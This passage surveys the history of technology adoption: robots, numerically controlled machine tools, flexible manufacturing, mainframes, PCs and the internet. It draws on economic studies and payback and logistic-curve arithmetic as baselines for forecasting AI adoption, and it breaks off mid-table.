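Large firms also owned most of the robots in Japan during its robot boom. Tani (1987), in *Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots*, estimated that at the end of 1984 small and medium-sized firms had 20% of all robots, and about a tenth as many per worker as large firms. Tani had sales by size of customer only for 1984 and 1985, when smaller firms accounted for about a quarter of robot sales by value, and assumed that their share had risen steadily from zero in 1977. If their share had been constant instead, smaller firms would have owned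 31% of the robots, or nearly a fifth as many per worker as large firms. Tani attributed much of the gap to the lower wages that small firms paid, which made robots less worth buying.

### How long large firms took to adopt

Surveys like these show how many firms have robots in a given year, but not how long firms waited before buying their first. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied that wait in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (1988), using data from random samples of 100 major US firms and 75 Japanese firms. For each industry, he measured the time from when the first firm used a robot to when half of the major potential users had one.

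In the United States this took an average of 12 years across ten industries, including cars, steel, appliances and aerospace, with a range of one to 20 years. In Japan it took an average of eight years across four broader industries, with a range of two to 15. Because the comparison includes only four Japanese industries, the choice of industries could explain some of the four-year difference. Numerically controlled machine tools had taken only about five years in the United States.

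Mansfield explained this differently, using a 1961 model of imitation between firms that produces a logistic curve. When he applied it to robots, Japan's later start accounted for its whole advantage, because Japanese firms could learn from earlier users in the United States and elsewhere. A country that starts late can therefore adopt a technology quickly, and a forecaster who counts only the years since the technology was invented will miss this.

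Mansfield's averages can be converted to the 10-to-90 measure by assuming that the first user in an industry is one major firm in a hundred and that all hundred eventually adopt. A logistic curve that climbs from 1% to 50% in 12 years takes about 11.5 years to go from 10% to 90%. If the climb to 50% takes eight years, going from 10% to 90% takes slightly less than eight. Both times are much shorter than the several decades that people often quote for robots.

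Mansfield studied major firms in industries where robots had an obvious use, and half had adopted them within about a decade. Three decades after that study, only 8.7% of all US manufacturing firms used robots. The two results are compatible because most manufacturers are small. A claim that robots spread quickly or slowly therefore needs to specify which firms it covers.

### How many robots do users have?

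A firm's first robot purchase was also a poor guide to how many it went on to buy. In Mansfield's samples, Japanese firms had four to eight times as many robots per employee in 1985 as American firms in the same industries, a much bigger difference than the one between eight and 12 years. Mansfield attributed much of the gap in robot numbers to the returns managers demanded. Japanese firms often bought robots that would yield 20% a year, while American firms often required 30% or more. Mansfield estimated that Japanese firms would have had at most half as many robots under the American standard, but even half would still have been two to four times the American level.

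Many US firms with robots still make little use of them. Acemoglu and colleagues report that 15% to 18% of firms using robots or AI described their use as high and about a third called it moderate, which leaves roughly half with low use. The low-use share is about the same among robot users with more than 25,000 employees.

Plants that do have robots have many of them on average. If a quarter of US manufacturing workers are at plants with robots, and there are 307 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers overall, then those plants have about 1,200 per 10,000, or one for every eight workers. That is roughly South Korea's national average. This estimate is rough because the share of workers is from 2022 and the robot density is from 2024. The biggest car plants also raise the average, so a typical plant with robots has far fewer.

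A similar calculation gives an upper limit on how fast US robot users have added robots. National density rose from 69 robots per 10,000 workers in 2004 to 307 in 2024, or by 7.7% a year. National density equals the share of workers at plants with robots multiplied by the density within those plants. Unless that share fell, density within robot-using plants grew by at most 7.7% a year, which means it took at least nine years to double. It probably took longer, because some of the national increase must have come from plants buying their first robots. In Germany, Deng and colleagues found that new users contributed substantially to the growth of the robot stock after 2014.

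## How fast did numerically controlled machine tools spread?

Numerically controlled (NC) machine tools spread slowly for about two decades, then faster once their makers could build cheap computers into them. By 1993, 46.9% of US plants in the main metal and machinery industries used NC, while only 8.6% used the most common type of robot. But fewer than one in twenty individual machine tools in American metalworking were numerically controlled in 1983, nearly three decades after NC went on sale.

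### From the Air Force to ordinary factories

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled (NC) milling machine in 1952. The US Air Force paid for the work because it wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which were slow and difficult to cut by hand. Commercial sales began in 1955, according to *CIM Diffusion* (Tchijov 1987), a study of US metalworking. Few manufacturers wanted the machines at first, so the Air Force bought more than a hundred for its contractors.

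Programming added to the expense of a numerically controlled machine. Someone in a planning office had to work out the cutter's path, often on a mainframe, and punch it onto tape. If the part came out wrong, the office had to correct the program and punch another tape. Small workshops usually had neither a mainframe nor a programmer.

Europe started only slightly later, with the first sale of a British-made NC machine to an industrial user in 1956, but it bought far fewer machines. A trade magazine estimated that the United States had about 12,500 NC machines in 1967 and Western Europe about 2,700, including 1,400 in England, 700 in West Germany and 60 in France. Ray (1969) cited this estimate in *The Diffusion of New Technology*, which gave early results from a project on ten industrial processes that Nabseth and Ray completed in a 1974 book. The counts are rough, as Ray's own inquiry had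 already found 178 machines in France in 1966 and he thought the English figure was too high.

Nearly all of Europe's early NC machines were in large firms. In Sweden, companies with more than 500 employees had over 90% of them in 1966. In the United Kingdom, firms with more than 1,500 employees had 85% of the machines in Ray's survey. Aerospace companies and their suppliers probably had about three quarters of the French machines and half of the British ones. France seems to have had about as many NC machines as West Germany in 1966, although West Germany's metalworking industry was almost twice as large. Ray's explanation was that France had a sizeable aircraft industry and West Germany did not. Early differences in adoption between countries therefore partly reflect the size of their aircraft industries.

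### How many firms and plants adopted NC?

NC spread quickly among major American firms. By Mansfield's figure, it took about five years to reach half of the major firms in an industry. *Technology and Productivity in the United States* (Mansfield, Mettler and Packard, 1980) gives five to ten years as the usual range for important new techniques. But Mansfield counted from the first purchase of an NC machine in each industry, so his figure leaves out any years when the whole industry waited, and it doesn't cover small firms.

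The best evidence on ordinary plants comes from two rounds of the Survey of Manufacturing Technology, which the U.S. Census Bureau sent to 10,526 plants in 1988 and 8,336 in 1993. Both rounds covered plants with at least 20 employees in five industries: fabricated metals, industrial machinery, electrical equipment, transport equipment and instruments. Little and Triest's *Technology Diffusion in U.S. Manufacturing* reports that in 1993 the share of plants using numerically controlled machine tools ranged from about 35% to 62% across the five industries. That year, 8.6% of plants used pick-and-place robots, which move parts from one spot to another, and 4.8% used other robots.

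By then, NC had clearly reached small plants. About 71% of the plants in the 1993 survey population had fewer than 100 employees. Even if every larger plant used NC, at least a quarter of these small plants must have used it for the overall share to reach 46.9%. Some small plants belonged to large companies, so this share is not directly comparable with Ray's figures for firms, but it is still a big change from the 1960s.

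It is less clear when most of these plants adopted NC, but the share using it was probably already levelling off by the late 1980s. *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms, 1996) compared the two surveys and found large increases only in computer-aided design and local computer networks, so the share of plants with NC can't have risen very much. Yet only 29.6% of plants in 1993 reported having used NC for more than five years, which seems to imply rapid growth after 1988. Part of the discrepancy is because about 11% of the plants in 1993 were less than five years old, so they could not have used NC for longer. Some managers may also have given the date of their current machines instead of their first. The use of robots other than the pick-and-place type fell between the two surveys.

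### What cheap computers changed

Because a CNC machine had a built-in computer, machinists didn't have to send a tape back to the office for every correction. That made NC more practical for small batches, where programming is a large part of the cost of each piece.

Tchijov found that the price of NC metal-cutting machines relative to conventional ones fell until 1964, rose from 1965 to 1971 and then fell again. Tchijov attributed the rise to expensive hardware in the first machines with computerised controls, and the later fall to a sharp drop in hardware costs. Microprocessors, which first went on sale in 1971, made the controls cheaper still. NC lathes and other turning machines cost about ten times as much as conventional ones at the beginning of the 1970s, eight times at the beginning of the 1980s and four times in 1985. The last drop may be exaggerated, because Tchijov switched statistical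 sources at about that time.

Foreign competition also lowered prices. Japanese manufacturers responded to the recession after 1981 by cutting prices and standardising their machines (Ayres, *US Competitiveness in Manufacturing*, 1989). Most of the NC machines that American factories installed in the 1980s came from abroad, and according to Tchijov, imports cost a third to a half as much as American machines. The United States had led in NC technology in the mid-1970s, but about 300 of its 800 machine-tool makers disappeared between 1981 and 1986.

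The ages of the machines in use in 1983 give an idea of whether NC's growth sped up.

| When the machine was new | Share that were NC |
|---|---|
| 1963 or earlier | 0.8% |
| 1964–73 | 2.6% |
| 1974–78 | 6.4% |
| 1979–83 | 17.3% |

The NC share grew by about 13% a year from the second period to the third and by about 22% a year from the third to the fourth, measured between the periods' midpoints. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the speed b rises from about 0.13 to 0.22. Rising from 10% to 90% would take about 35 years at the first speed and 20 at the second. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have expected about 11% of the machines bought in 1979–83 to be NC, but the actual share was 17.3%.

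The table covers only machines that were still in use in 1983. If factories scrapped early tape-controlled machines sooner than conventional machines of the same age, the true early shares were higher than the table shows, and the acceleration was smaller. However, Tchijov's production figures for metal-cutting machines also show NC's share accelerating when measured in units. Measured by value, the share rose in something closer to a straight line, because factories were getting more NC machines for their money.

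NC is the clearest case among these older technologies of a later version spreading faster than the first. An average over the whole period from 1952 hides this change in speed. Anyone who uses NC as a baseline for AI therefore has to decide whether today's AI systems are more like the tape-controlled machines of the 1950s or the computer-controlled ones of the late 1970s.

### How much of a user's equipment was NC?

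Most plants were still far from full use of NC when they bought their first machine. Battisti and Stoneman (2003), in *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology*, studied computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools in the British metalworking and engineering industries. They used later data to reconstruct the technology's earlier spread and found that its use within firms lagged behind its spread between firms throughout. Many years after CNC first appeared, most firms could be using it while it still produced only a small part of the industry's output.

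In 1983, 4.7% of all machine tools in US metalworking were NC, or roughly 100,000 out of 2.2 million. If the plants that used NC owned half of all machine tools, NC machines made up 9.4% of their equipment, and if they owned a quarter, the figure was 19%. Either way, a typical user still had mostly conventional machines 28 years after NC went on sale. Old machine tools stay in service for decades, so the NC share of all machines was much lower than the 17.3% among the newest ones.

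Machine counts understate NC's importance. In the mid-1980s, NC machines made up about 6% of US machine-tool production in units but 45% by value, because the average NC metal-cutting machine cost 13 times as much as a conventional one. One machining centre, a computer-controlled machine that combines drilling, milling and boring, could also replace several older machines. The total number of machine tools in US metalworking fell by about a quarter in the decade before Tchijov's study, which raised the NC share even in factories that bought no new machines.

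Economists had usually explained slow conversion within a firm by the time it takes to learn about a technology. Battisti and Stoneman (2005), in *The intra-firm diffusion of new process technologies*, tested whether firms instead convert only as much of their work as is profitable, and found that British data on CNC were consistent with this. If they are right, a firm with a few CNC machines may already have as many as are currently profitable, and more experience alone won't lead it to buy more.

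Some plants also dropped technologies they had already adopted. McGuckin and colleagues followed 17 advanced technologies, including NC, from 1988 to 1993. The average plant made about four changes, adding some technologies and dropping others, for a net gain of less than one. They concluded that plants had to try a technology to find out whether it suited them, so a first purchase was often an experiment.

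### Did managers want lower costs or more control?

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers chose NC partly to take control of production away from machinists. Skilled machinists had decided how to cut a part and how fast to work, but with NC, a programmer in an office made many of those decisions in advance. Noble's main evidence is a rival technology from the 1940s called record-playback. A machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then replayed them to make copies. This kept the programming on the shop floor. General Electric and other companies developed record-playback, but industry largely abandoned it in favour of NC, and Noble thought managers' distrust of machinists was an important reason.

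Economists explain the spread of NC by its cost and profitability. In Mansfield's model of imitation, a firm is more likely to adopt a technology when more of its competitors use it and when it is more profitable, and less likely when it requires a larger investment. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied the spread of NC while the machines still ran on tape, in *The Diffusion of a Major Manufacturing Innovation*. Romeo (1975) examined why some industries and firms adopted NC faster than others, in *Interindustry and Interfirm Differences in the Rate of Diffusion of an Innovation*, and later applied a version of Mansfield's model to NC.

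The pattern of purchases mostly supports the economists. Drilling machines are the cheapest metal-cutting machines, at about $4,000 each, so an expensive NC version was often not worth buying. NC's share of drilling-machine production peaked at 2.3% in the mid-1960s and was 1.5% at the beginning of the 1980s. Among turning machines, where the price gap had narrowed, it reached 35% of units. The comparison is imperfect, because machining centres took over some of the drilling and because drill operators are less skilled, which gave managers less reason to want to replace them. Still, a general wish for control doesn't explain why NC spread so much faster in one type of machine than another.

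NC could also do work that a machinist could not. Ray cites boards for rocket assemblies with 800 very precisely drilled holes, which had been unthinkable before. Record-playback would have been little help with parts like these, since someone had to make the first one by hand. The Air Force therefore had a technical reason to prefer NC, but that doesn't explain why factories making simpler parts should have followed.

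Interviews with production managers at sixty engineering and metalworking businesses in Quebec and Ontario also point to technical reasons for adopting NC. But a manager who wanted to weaken the machinists might not say so in an interview, which is why Noble relied on company records and the history of the rejected alternative.

Managers may also have favoured labour-saving machines because they overestimated what the machines would earn, without having a sound financial case or wanting more control. Ayres described how standard accounting rules led American managers to concentrate too much on cutting labour costs, even though direct labour had fallen from 25% of manufacturing costs in 1970 to about 15%. McGuckin and colleagues found that plants with more advanced technology were more productive mainly because plants that were already productive adopted it. They found much weaker evidence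 that adopting the technology made plants more productive.

Noble's argument explains how engineers designed NC and who wrote the programs better than it explains how fast NC spread. CNC, the version that spread fastest, made it easier to program at the machine, so it could give machinists back some of their control. Price and the type of work are better guides for forecasting adoption.

### Flexible manufacturing systems

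Manufacturers next connected NC machines into flexible manufacturing systems. In these systems, automatic handling equipment links the machines, a central computer runs them, and the group can switch between different parts with little manual work. In *The Diffusion of Flexible Manufacturing Systems in Japan, Europe and the United States*, Mansfield (1993) collected data from about 175 firms to test the common claim that American firms were slow to introduce these systems. Ayres believed the claim, and also believed that Japan, Sweden and West Germany had moved ahead in using both NC tools and flexible systems.

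By 1993, 12.7% of the US plants in the Census Bureau's survey used flexible manufacturing, about a quarter of the share that used numerically controlled machine tools. Little and Triest report that only 3.8% of plants said they had used flexible manufacturing for more than five years. The 12.7% figure overstates the use of full systems because it includes flexible cells, which can be much smaller.

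Some American companies tried to skip a stage by building whole factories around linked computers, with mixed results. General Motors spent $500 million on an assembly plant at Hamtramck, Michigan, that reportedly did no better on quality or productivity than GM's much less automated joint venture with Toyota in California. At a new Westinghouse circuit-board plant in Texas, 95% of boards were perfect on the first pass, compared with 15% to 20% at the parent plant in Baltimore. Ayres thought the main lesson of the failures was that companies had paid too little attention to simplifying production before computerising it.

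## How fast did computers spread, and do newer technologies spread faster?

In 1984, seven years after the first mass-market personal computers (PCs) went on sale, a quarter of American workers used a computer at work. A little over half did in 2003. The internet spread faster than the PC, and data covering two centuries suggest that newer technologies generally reach countries sooner than older ones did. But organisations have often taken much longer to use a technology heavily, or to get more output from it, than to buy it.

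### Computers at work and at home

The figures for workers come from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the US unemployment rate, which included questions about computers every few years. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1998), in *Computing Inequality*, used it to measure the share of workers aged 18 to 64 who directly used a computer keyboard at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) continues the series for workers aged 16 and over. The figures for homes come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), and those for the internet at work in 1997 and 2000 come from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

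| Year | Workers using a computer at work | Workers using the internet at work | Homes with a computer | Homes using the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 25.1% | – | 8.2% | – |
| 1989 | 37.4% | – | 15.0% | – |
| 1993 | 46.6% | – | 22.9% | – |
| 1997 | – | 16% | 36.6% | 18.0% |
| 2000 | – | 26% | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| 2001 | 53.3% | 38.3% | 56.3% | 50.4% |
| 2003 | 55.5% | 41.7% | 61.8% | 54.7% |
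| 2009 | – | – | – | 68.7% |

Computer use at work grew by about 2.4 percentage points a year until 1993 and by less than one point a year over the next decade. The wider age range in the later surveys exaggerates the slowdown a little, because teenagers and people over 65 use computers less at work. Growth probably slowed mainly because most office workers already had a computer. In 2003, about 80% of managers and professionals used one at work, compared with 26% of workers in production and transport.

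A forecaster in 1993 could easily have missed the slowdown. A logistic curve drawn through the 1984 and 1993 figures gives 36.3% for 1989 if the ceiling is 100%, and 38.0% if the ceiling is 60%. The actual figure was 37.4%, so both curves would have looked right. But for 2003 the first curve gives 72% and the second 57%, and the actual figure was 55.5%. The first curve takes 41 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, and the second takes 25.

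How long computers took to spread also depends on the start date. Some of the people counted in 1984 were using terminals connected to mainframes, the large central computers that businesses had used extensively since the late 1950s and early 1960s. The share of workers using a computer at work reached half in the late 1990s, about 20 years after the first mass-market PCs but nearly 40 years after mainframes became common in business.

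Half of American homes had a computer by 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market PCs. Half used the internet by 2001, only six years after it opened to commercial use. The internet spread faster partly because a family that already owned a computer needed little more than a modem and a subscription. The number of homes using the internet rose from about half the number with a computer in 1997 to about nine tenths in 2001. Growth then slowed, and home internet use rose by only 18 percentage points in the next eight years.

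It took about 14 years from 1977 for 42% of workers to use a computer at work, and about eight years for the same share to use the internet there. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC had, counting each from its first mass-market product, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*.

### From mainframes to networked machines

In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) studied in detail how companies moved from mainframes to client/server computing, which became an alternative in the late 1980s. Household surveys can't show this kind of change in an organisation's systems. In client/server computing, PCs on employees' desks handled the screens and simple analysis, and requested data over a network from shared machines called servers. Technologists expected companies to switch quickly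 because mainframe systems were hard to use and slow to change.

Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American sites that had a mainframe in 1989, nearly 60% of all such sites. By the end of 1994, about 60% had bought at least one server, or 42% under a stricter definition. Only 15% had retired their last mainframe. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, since about a fifth of the sites dropped out of the survey.

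Engineers and scientists moved first. The early industries, which included oil and gas, chemicals, electrical equipment and instruments, accounted for roughly a fifth of the sites. Banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the slowest, in a group that made up about 45% of sites. A geologist who needs a faster machine for simulations can switch without disrupting many other people's work. Switching is harder for a bank, because its cash-machine network has to work all the time and it has built accounts, call centres and daily procedures around that network.

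This order contradicted a popular theory of the time, which held that the most complex organisations would switch first because mainframes caused them the most trouble. Bresnahan and Greenstein explained the order by the cost of co-invention, the work users do to make a technology useful to them. A bank that changed its computers also had to rewrite programs and redesign jobs while still serving customers.

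They also tested whether computer departments had delayed the change to protect their own expertise. Complex sites that had written much of their own software did start later, but they were no slower to retire their mainframes, which is hard to explain if their staff were determined to block the switch. A second possibility was that IBM and other mainframe makers had locked in their customers. Customers with close ties to these makers also tended to start late, but there was little sign that they finished late. The sites that were slowest to finish depended on software from independent companies, many of which served small markets and had no reason to rewrite their products.

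Plant size was the best predictor of robot use, while the size of a site's mainframes made no clear difference. But every site in the study was large enough to have a mainframe, so we can't infer much about small firms from these results.

Switching to the new networks was harder than buying the hardware. It had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of a computer centre's budget, and most of the rest went on running and maintaining the systems. Programmers who understood the networks were scarce and expensive, and basic programming tools were hard to find at first. Some sites ran the old and new systems side by side, sometimes for many months, in case the new one failed. Switching became easier as tools improved, and over time a smaller share of switches took more than a year to reduce mainframe capacity.

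The evidence for co-invention is indirect. Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred how difficult switching was from each site's list of important software, and did not measure its cost or value. Still, the contrast between engineers and banks appeared in both the software lists and the differences between industries.

If they are right, learning from earlier users helps less than Mansfield's model of imitation implies. An oil company's experience with simulations is of little use to an insurer that has to rebuild its claims system. The organisations with the most to gain from a technology may then adopt it last, and early growth among those that can adopt it easily would be a poor guide to when the others will.

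### The delay between spending and productivity

In 1987, after American companies had spent heavily on computers for years, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists have offered several explanations for this gap between computer use and measured productivity.

The economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric motor in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach about half until around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first used electricity to turn the same shafts. The larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own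 motor, which let them build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Factory productivity grew rapidly in the 1920s, about four decades after the first power stations.

David argues that owners had to redesign the factory to benefit from the motor, and that redesigning didn't pay while the old building and its steam engine still had years of use left. The mainframe sites similarly kept their old machines and put new work on the servers, so total mainframe capacity continued to grow even as servers spread.

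Another, simpler explanation for Solow's puzzle is that businesses owned too few computers to raise national productivity growth by much. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel pointed out in 1994 that computers were still only about 2% of the capital that American businesses owned, so even very profitable computers could not have had a large effect. On this view, firms' difficulty in using computers mattered less.

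Data on individual firms can help separate the two explanations, because they show what happened at firms that bought computers. *Computing Productivity* (2003), by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, covers 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, a firm that added computers gained about as much output as the computers cost to own and run, which is an ordinary return on an investment. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms were also making slow, expensive changes to their organisation, which ordinary accounts do not record as investment.

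Data errors could explain part of this pattern, because a mistake in one year's computer count distorts a one-year change more than a seven-year change. Firms that were improving for other reasons may also have bought more computers. But a gain several times the cost of the hardware is less surprising if hardware is a small part of what firms spend to make computers useful.

Growth in American businesses' output per hour eventually rose, from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and then slowed again. Some of the improvement came from the companies that made computers. The timing fits a delay of roughly two decades after the first mass-market PCs, but this is one episode, and economists still disagree about how much of the speedup computers caused.

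### Two centuries of adoption lags

Two technologies, computers and the internet, are too few to establish a trend. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including some in transport, telecommunications, health care, steel and electricity. Industrial robots are not among them.

Old statistics rarely record when a country first used a technology. They more often record totals, such as the number of trucks or the amount of electricity produced, and sometimes only from a date long after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn therefore estimated the starting date from the shape of the growth that followed. In their model, a technology is a stream of improving versions. When a country has only a few versions in use, each extra one raises productivity a lot, and later ones add less. From their equation for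 the technology's productivity, its growth rate works out as:

growth rate = g / (1 − exp(−g × n / m))

Here n is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country, g is the rate at which new versions improve, and m sets how much a wider choice of versions is worth. With invented values of 2% for g and 0.3 for m, growth is 7.1% a year after five years, 3.2% after 15 and 2.1% after 40. If growth in the same year is 7.1% in one country and 3.2% in another, the first country adopted the technology ten years later. A richer country may have more trucks at every date, but that raises its whole curve without changing where it bends.

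By this method, countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), the average was 47 years and the standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to individual cases. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries accounted for 18%. About a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data did not give a precise and plausible estimate.

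The 45 years is the average time from a technology's invention to its first adoption in a country, in a sample where most countries were not rich. It does not include the time the technology then took to spread through the country's economy. Mansfield's 12 years for robots in American industries are counted from the first use by a firm in each industry, so the two figures measure different stages and could be added together.

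Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before the internet or recent globalisation. Part of it could be an artefact, because a technology that was 25 years old when the data ended cannot show a lag of 45 years, and the countries that had not yet adopted it might be missing from its average. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which extended the analysis to 31 technologies and 139 countries, also found falling lags, with an average of 41 years, but adding recent technologies does not rule out the same artefact.

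*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, measures the speed-up differently, by how quickly countries' levels of use became more alike. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. They also found that technologies do not follow a logistic curve, the textbook S-curve, once the measure includes how much each adopter uses the technology. The uneven growth of the world's robot stock is therefore less unusual than that curve would suggest.

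### Earlier arrival and depth of use

A country can adopt a technology early and still use little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) separated timing from long-run use by comparing each country's adoption curve with a common one. A curve shifted to the right means the technology arrived later, and a curve shifted downward means the country uses less of it in the long run. A 2022 version of the paper covers 25 technologies in 139 countries.

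They found that poor countries' adoption lags had moved closer to those of rich countries over the two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used technologies had widened. A poor country in the nineteenth century might wait many decades for a new technology, whereas poor countries now get new technologies much sooner. In the extension to 31 technologies, developing economies used technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies did.

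This seems to conflict with the finding that levels of use became more alike. Both can be true if poor countries narrow the gap with rich ones over the life of each technology, but the gap that remains is larger for each new technology.

Rich countries also differed more in how heavily they used robots than in how soon they first used them. Japanese firms were only somewhat quicker than American ones to buy a first robot, but they eventually owned several times as many per employee.

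### Adjusting a robot baseline

If adoption lags are getting shorter, an average of past technologies will overestimate how long a new one takes to spread. The PC took 23 years to reach half of American homes and the internet took six. Their average, 14.5 years, is more than twice as long as the internet took. A forecaster who thinks lags are shortening should give recent technologies more weight or extrapolate the trend.

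The trend is less clear for factory machines. Numerical control is older than the robot but spread faster among major American firms. Flexible manufacturing systems are newer than both, and few plants used them by 1993. These are only three technologies, but the newer ones spread more slowly. The long-run trend may partly reflect a shift from technologies that took decades to build, such as railways and power networks, to ones that did not, such as phones and software. If so, a forecaster would learn more from what a new technology requires than from when it was invented.

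The case for forecasting faster spread is also stronger for first use than for deep use. Comin and Mestieri compared poor countries with rich ones, so their results don't show whether rich countries have become faster or slower at reaching deep use. The mainframe study, which is closer to that question, found that only 15% of sites had finished the switch when 60% had begun it.

These differences affect how far to adjust each robot figure. Mansfield's figure is 12 years for half of major firms to adopt robots, and a forecaster might cut it to six because newer technologies arrive sooner. The same evidence gives much less reason to halve the time American plants with robots took to double their number of robots per worker, which was nine years or more.

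## What held robots, machine tools and computers back?

For many firms, the new machines were not profitable, or no machine on sale could do the work. These two barriers limit how many firms ever adopt. The long life of existing equipment and the effort of reorganising mostly slow down firms that have already started. There is much less evidence that unions, regulations or subsidies changed the pace.

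### Profitability and the size of the outlay

Mansfield built his 1961 model of imitation on 12 innovations in four industries: brewing, coal, steel and railways. Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, sets out the steps. Mansfield began with the firms that had not yet adopted an innovation and considered what share of them would do so in the next period. He made this share depend on earlier adoption, profitability and cost, which with some simplification gives a logistic curve. Mansfield then fitted a curve to each innovation and tried to explain why some had a higher speed, b, than others. His 1961 article, *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, gives the result:

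b = industry constant + 0.530 × π − 0.027 × S

Here π is relative profitability, which is the payback period firms normally require divided by the payback period of the innovation. If firms want their money back within four years and a machine returns it in two, π is 2. S is the initial investment as a percentage of the average firm's total assets. The constant is −0.52 for steel and ranges from −0.59 for railways to −0.29 for brewing.

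For a steel innovation with profitability π = 2 and an investment S of 2% of assets, the growth rate b is 0.486, so adoption takes about nine years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If π falls to 1.5, b drops to 0.221 and the same rise takes 20 years. If π stays at 2 but the investment doubles to 4% of assets, it takes about ten years. A fairly small difference in profitability can therefore make one technology spread much faster than another.

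Metcalfe reports that profitability and capital cost typically accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in speed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mansfield estimated six numbers (four constants and two slopes) from only 12 innovations. However, Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that he and others later got similar results in other industries and countries. A more serious problem is that profitability changes as a technology spreads. Suppliers cut prices and improve their machines, and makers of the old technology often improve theirs too. A forecaster who puts today's profitability into the equation assumes that none of this will happen.

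The main alternative is a threshold model, in which each firm adopts once its own savings exceed its own cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the savings from a robot are spread evenly across firms, from nothing to $100,000 a year. If owning and running the robot costs $80,000 a year, 20% of firms will buy one. If the cost falls to $60,000, 40% will. In practice, most firms' savings lie near the middle of the range, so a steady fall in cost reaches them at about the same time, and adoption can still follow an S-curve.

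The two models fit the same curve but imply different forecasts. *Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski) describes the standard "epidemic" model, in which lack of information limits how fast firms adopt. If that model is right, the remaining firms will follow once they have seen enough successful users. In a threshold model, the remaining firms may know all about the technology and be right to refuse it, so they will wait until costs fall, wages rise or the machine improves. *Adoption of Innovations* (Heiman, McWilliams and Zilberman, 2022) notes that learning still matters in threshold models because it changes firms' costs and their view of the technology's value.

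The tractor shows that a technology can spread slowly even when ignorance and inertia aren't holding it back. American farmers took from 1910 to 1960 to replace their horses with tractors. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* found that this pace was consistent with a simple model in which farmers chose the cheaper method. Early tractors were poor, and although horses needed much more labour, they stayed competitive until farm wages rose.

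### The cost of a working robot cell

Besides the arm and its gripper or welding gun, a factory needs fixtures to hold the parts, fences or sensors to protect workers, a program, and someone to connect it all to the rest of the line. Together these make up a robot cell. *The Strategic Evolution of the Robotics Industry* (Schatz, 1983) gives typical costs for complete systems in the United States.

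| Use | Typical system cost, early 1980s | Main costs besides the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Moving materials | $75,000 | Few accessories |
| Loading machines | $100,000 | Coordinating the robot with the machine |
| Spray painting | $110,000 | Tooling, up to 35% |
| Assembly | $130,000 | Sensors and controls, up to 35%; installation and engineering, 25% |
| Welding | $160,000 | Tooling, up to 35% |

For an assembly system at the top of these ranges, sensors, controls, installation and engineering made up $78,000 of the $130,000 total, leaving $52,000 for the arm and everything else.

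Robot arms have since become much cheaper. *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers* (Leigh, Lee and Kraft) cites an estimate that an industrial robot cost more than $130,000 in 1995 but less than $30,000 by the late 2010s. Integration, the work of turning an arm into a working cell, can still cost up to four times as much as the equipment, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. At that limit, a $30,000 arm needs another $120,000 of work, so even a free arm would cut the total by only a fifth. If integration had also cost $120,000 in 1995, the price of a complete cell would have fallen by 40% while the price of the arm fell by 77%. This helps explain why most small factories still don't have robots, even though arms are now cheap.

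Integration is also largely a fixed cost. A plant that installs ten identical cells can reuse most of the engineering and programming from the first, so it pays less per cell than a plant that needs only one. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of automation, firms pay a fixed cost for each task they automate, so large firms automate more.

Suppliers struggled with the same cost. Unimation, which made the first factory robots, expected to sell a standard machine but had to customise its robots and provide a lot of engineering support. Schatz reports that the company sold only 10 to 50 systems a year from 1962 to 1967 and lost money until 1975.

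### A payback example

Japanese figures from the 1970s show how wages, prices and working hours together affect a robot's payback period. They come from a report by Paul Aron, an analyst at Daiwa Securities, in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982). The figures are for a playback robot, which repeats movements an operator has taught it. The payback periods assume that the robot replaces one worker on each shift and costs nothing to install or run.

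| Year | Price of a playback robot | Yearly cost of a worker | Payback, one shift | Payback, two shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | ¥12.0 million | ¥0.99 million | 12.1 years | 6.1 years |
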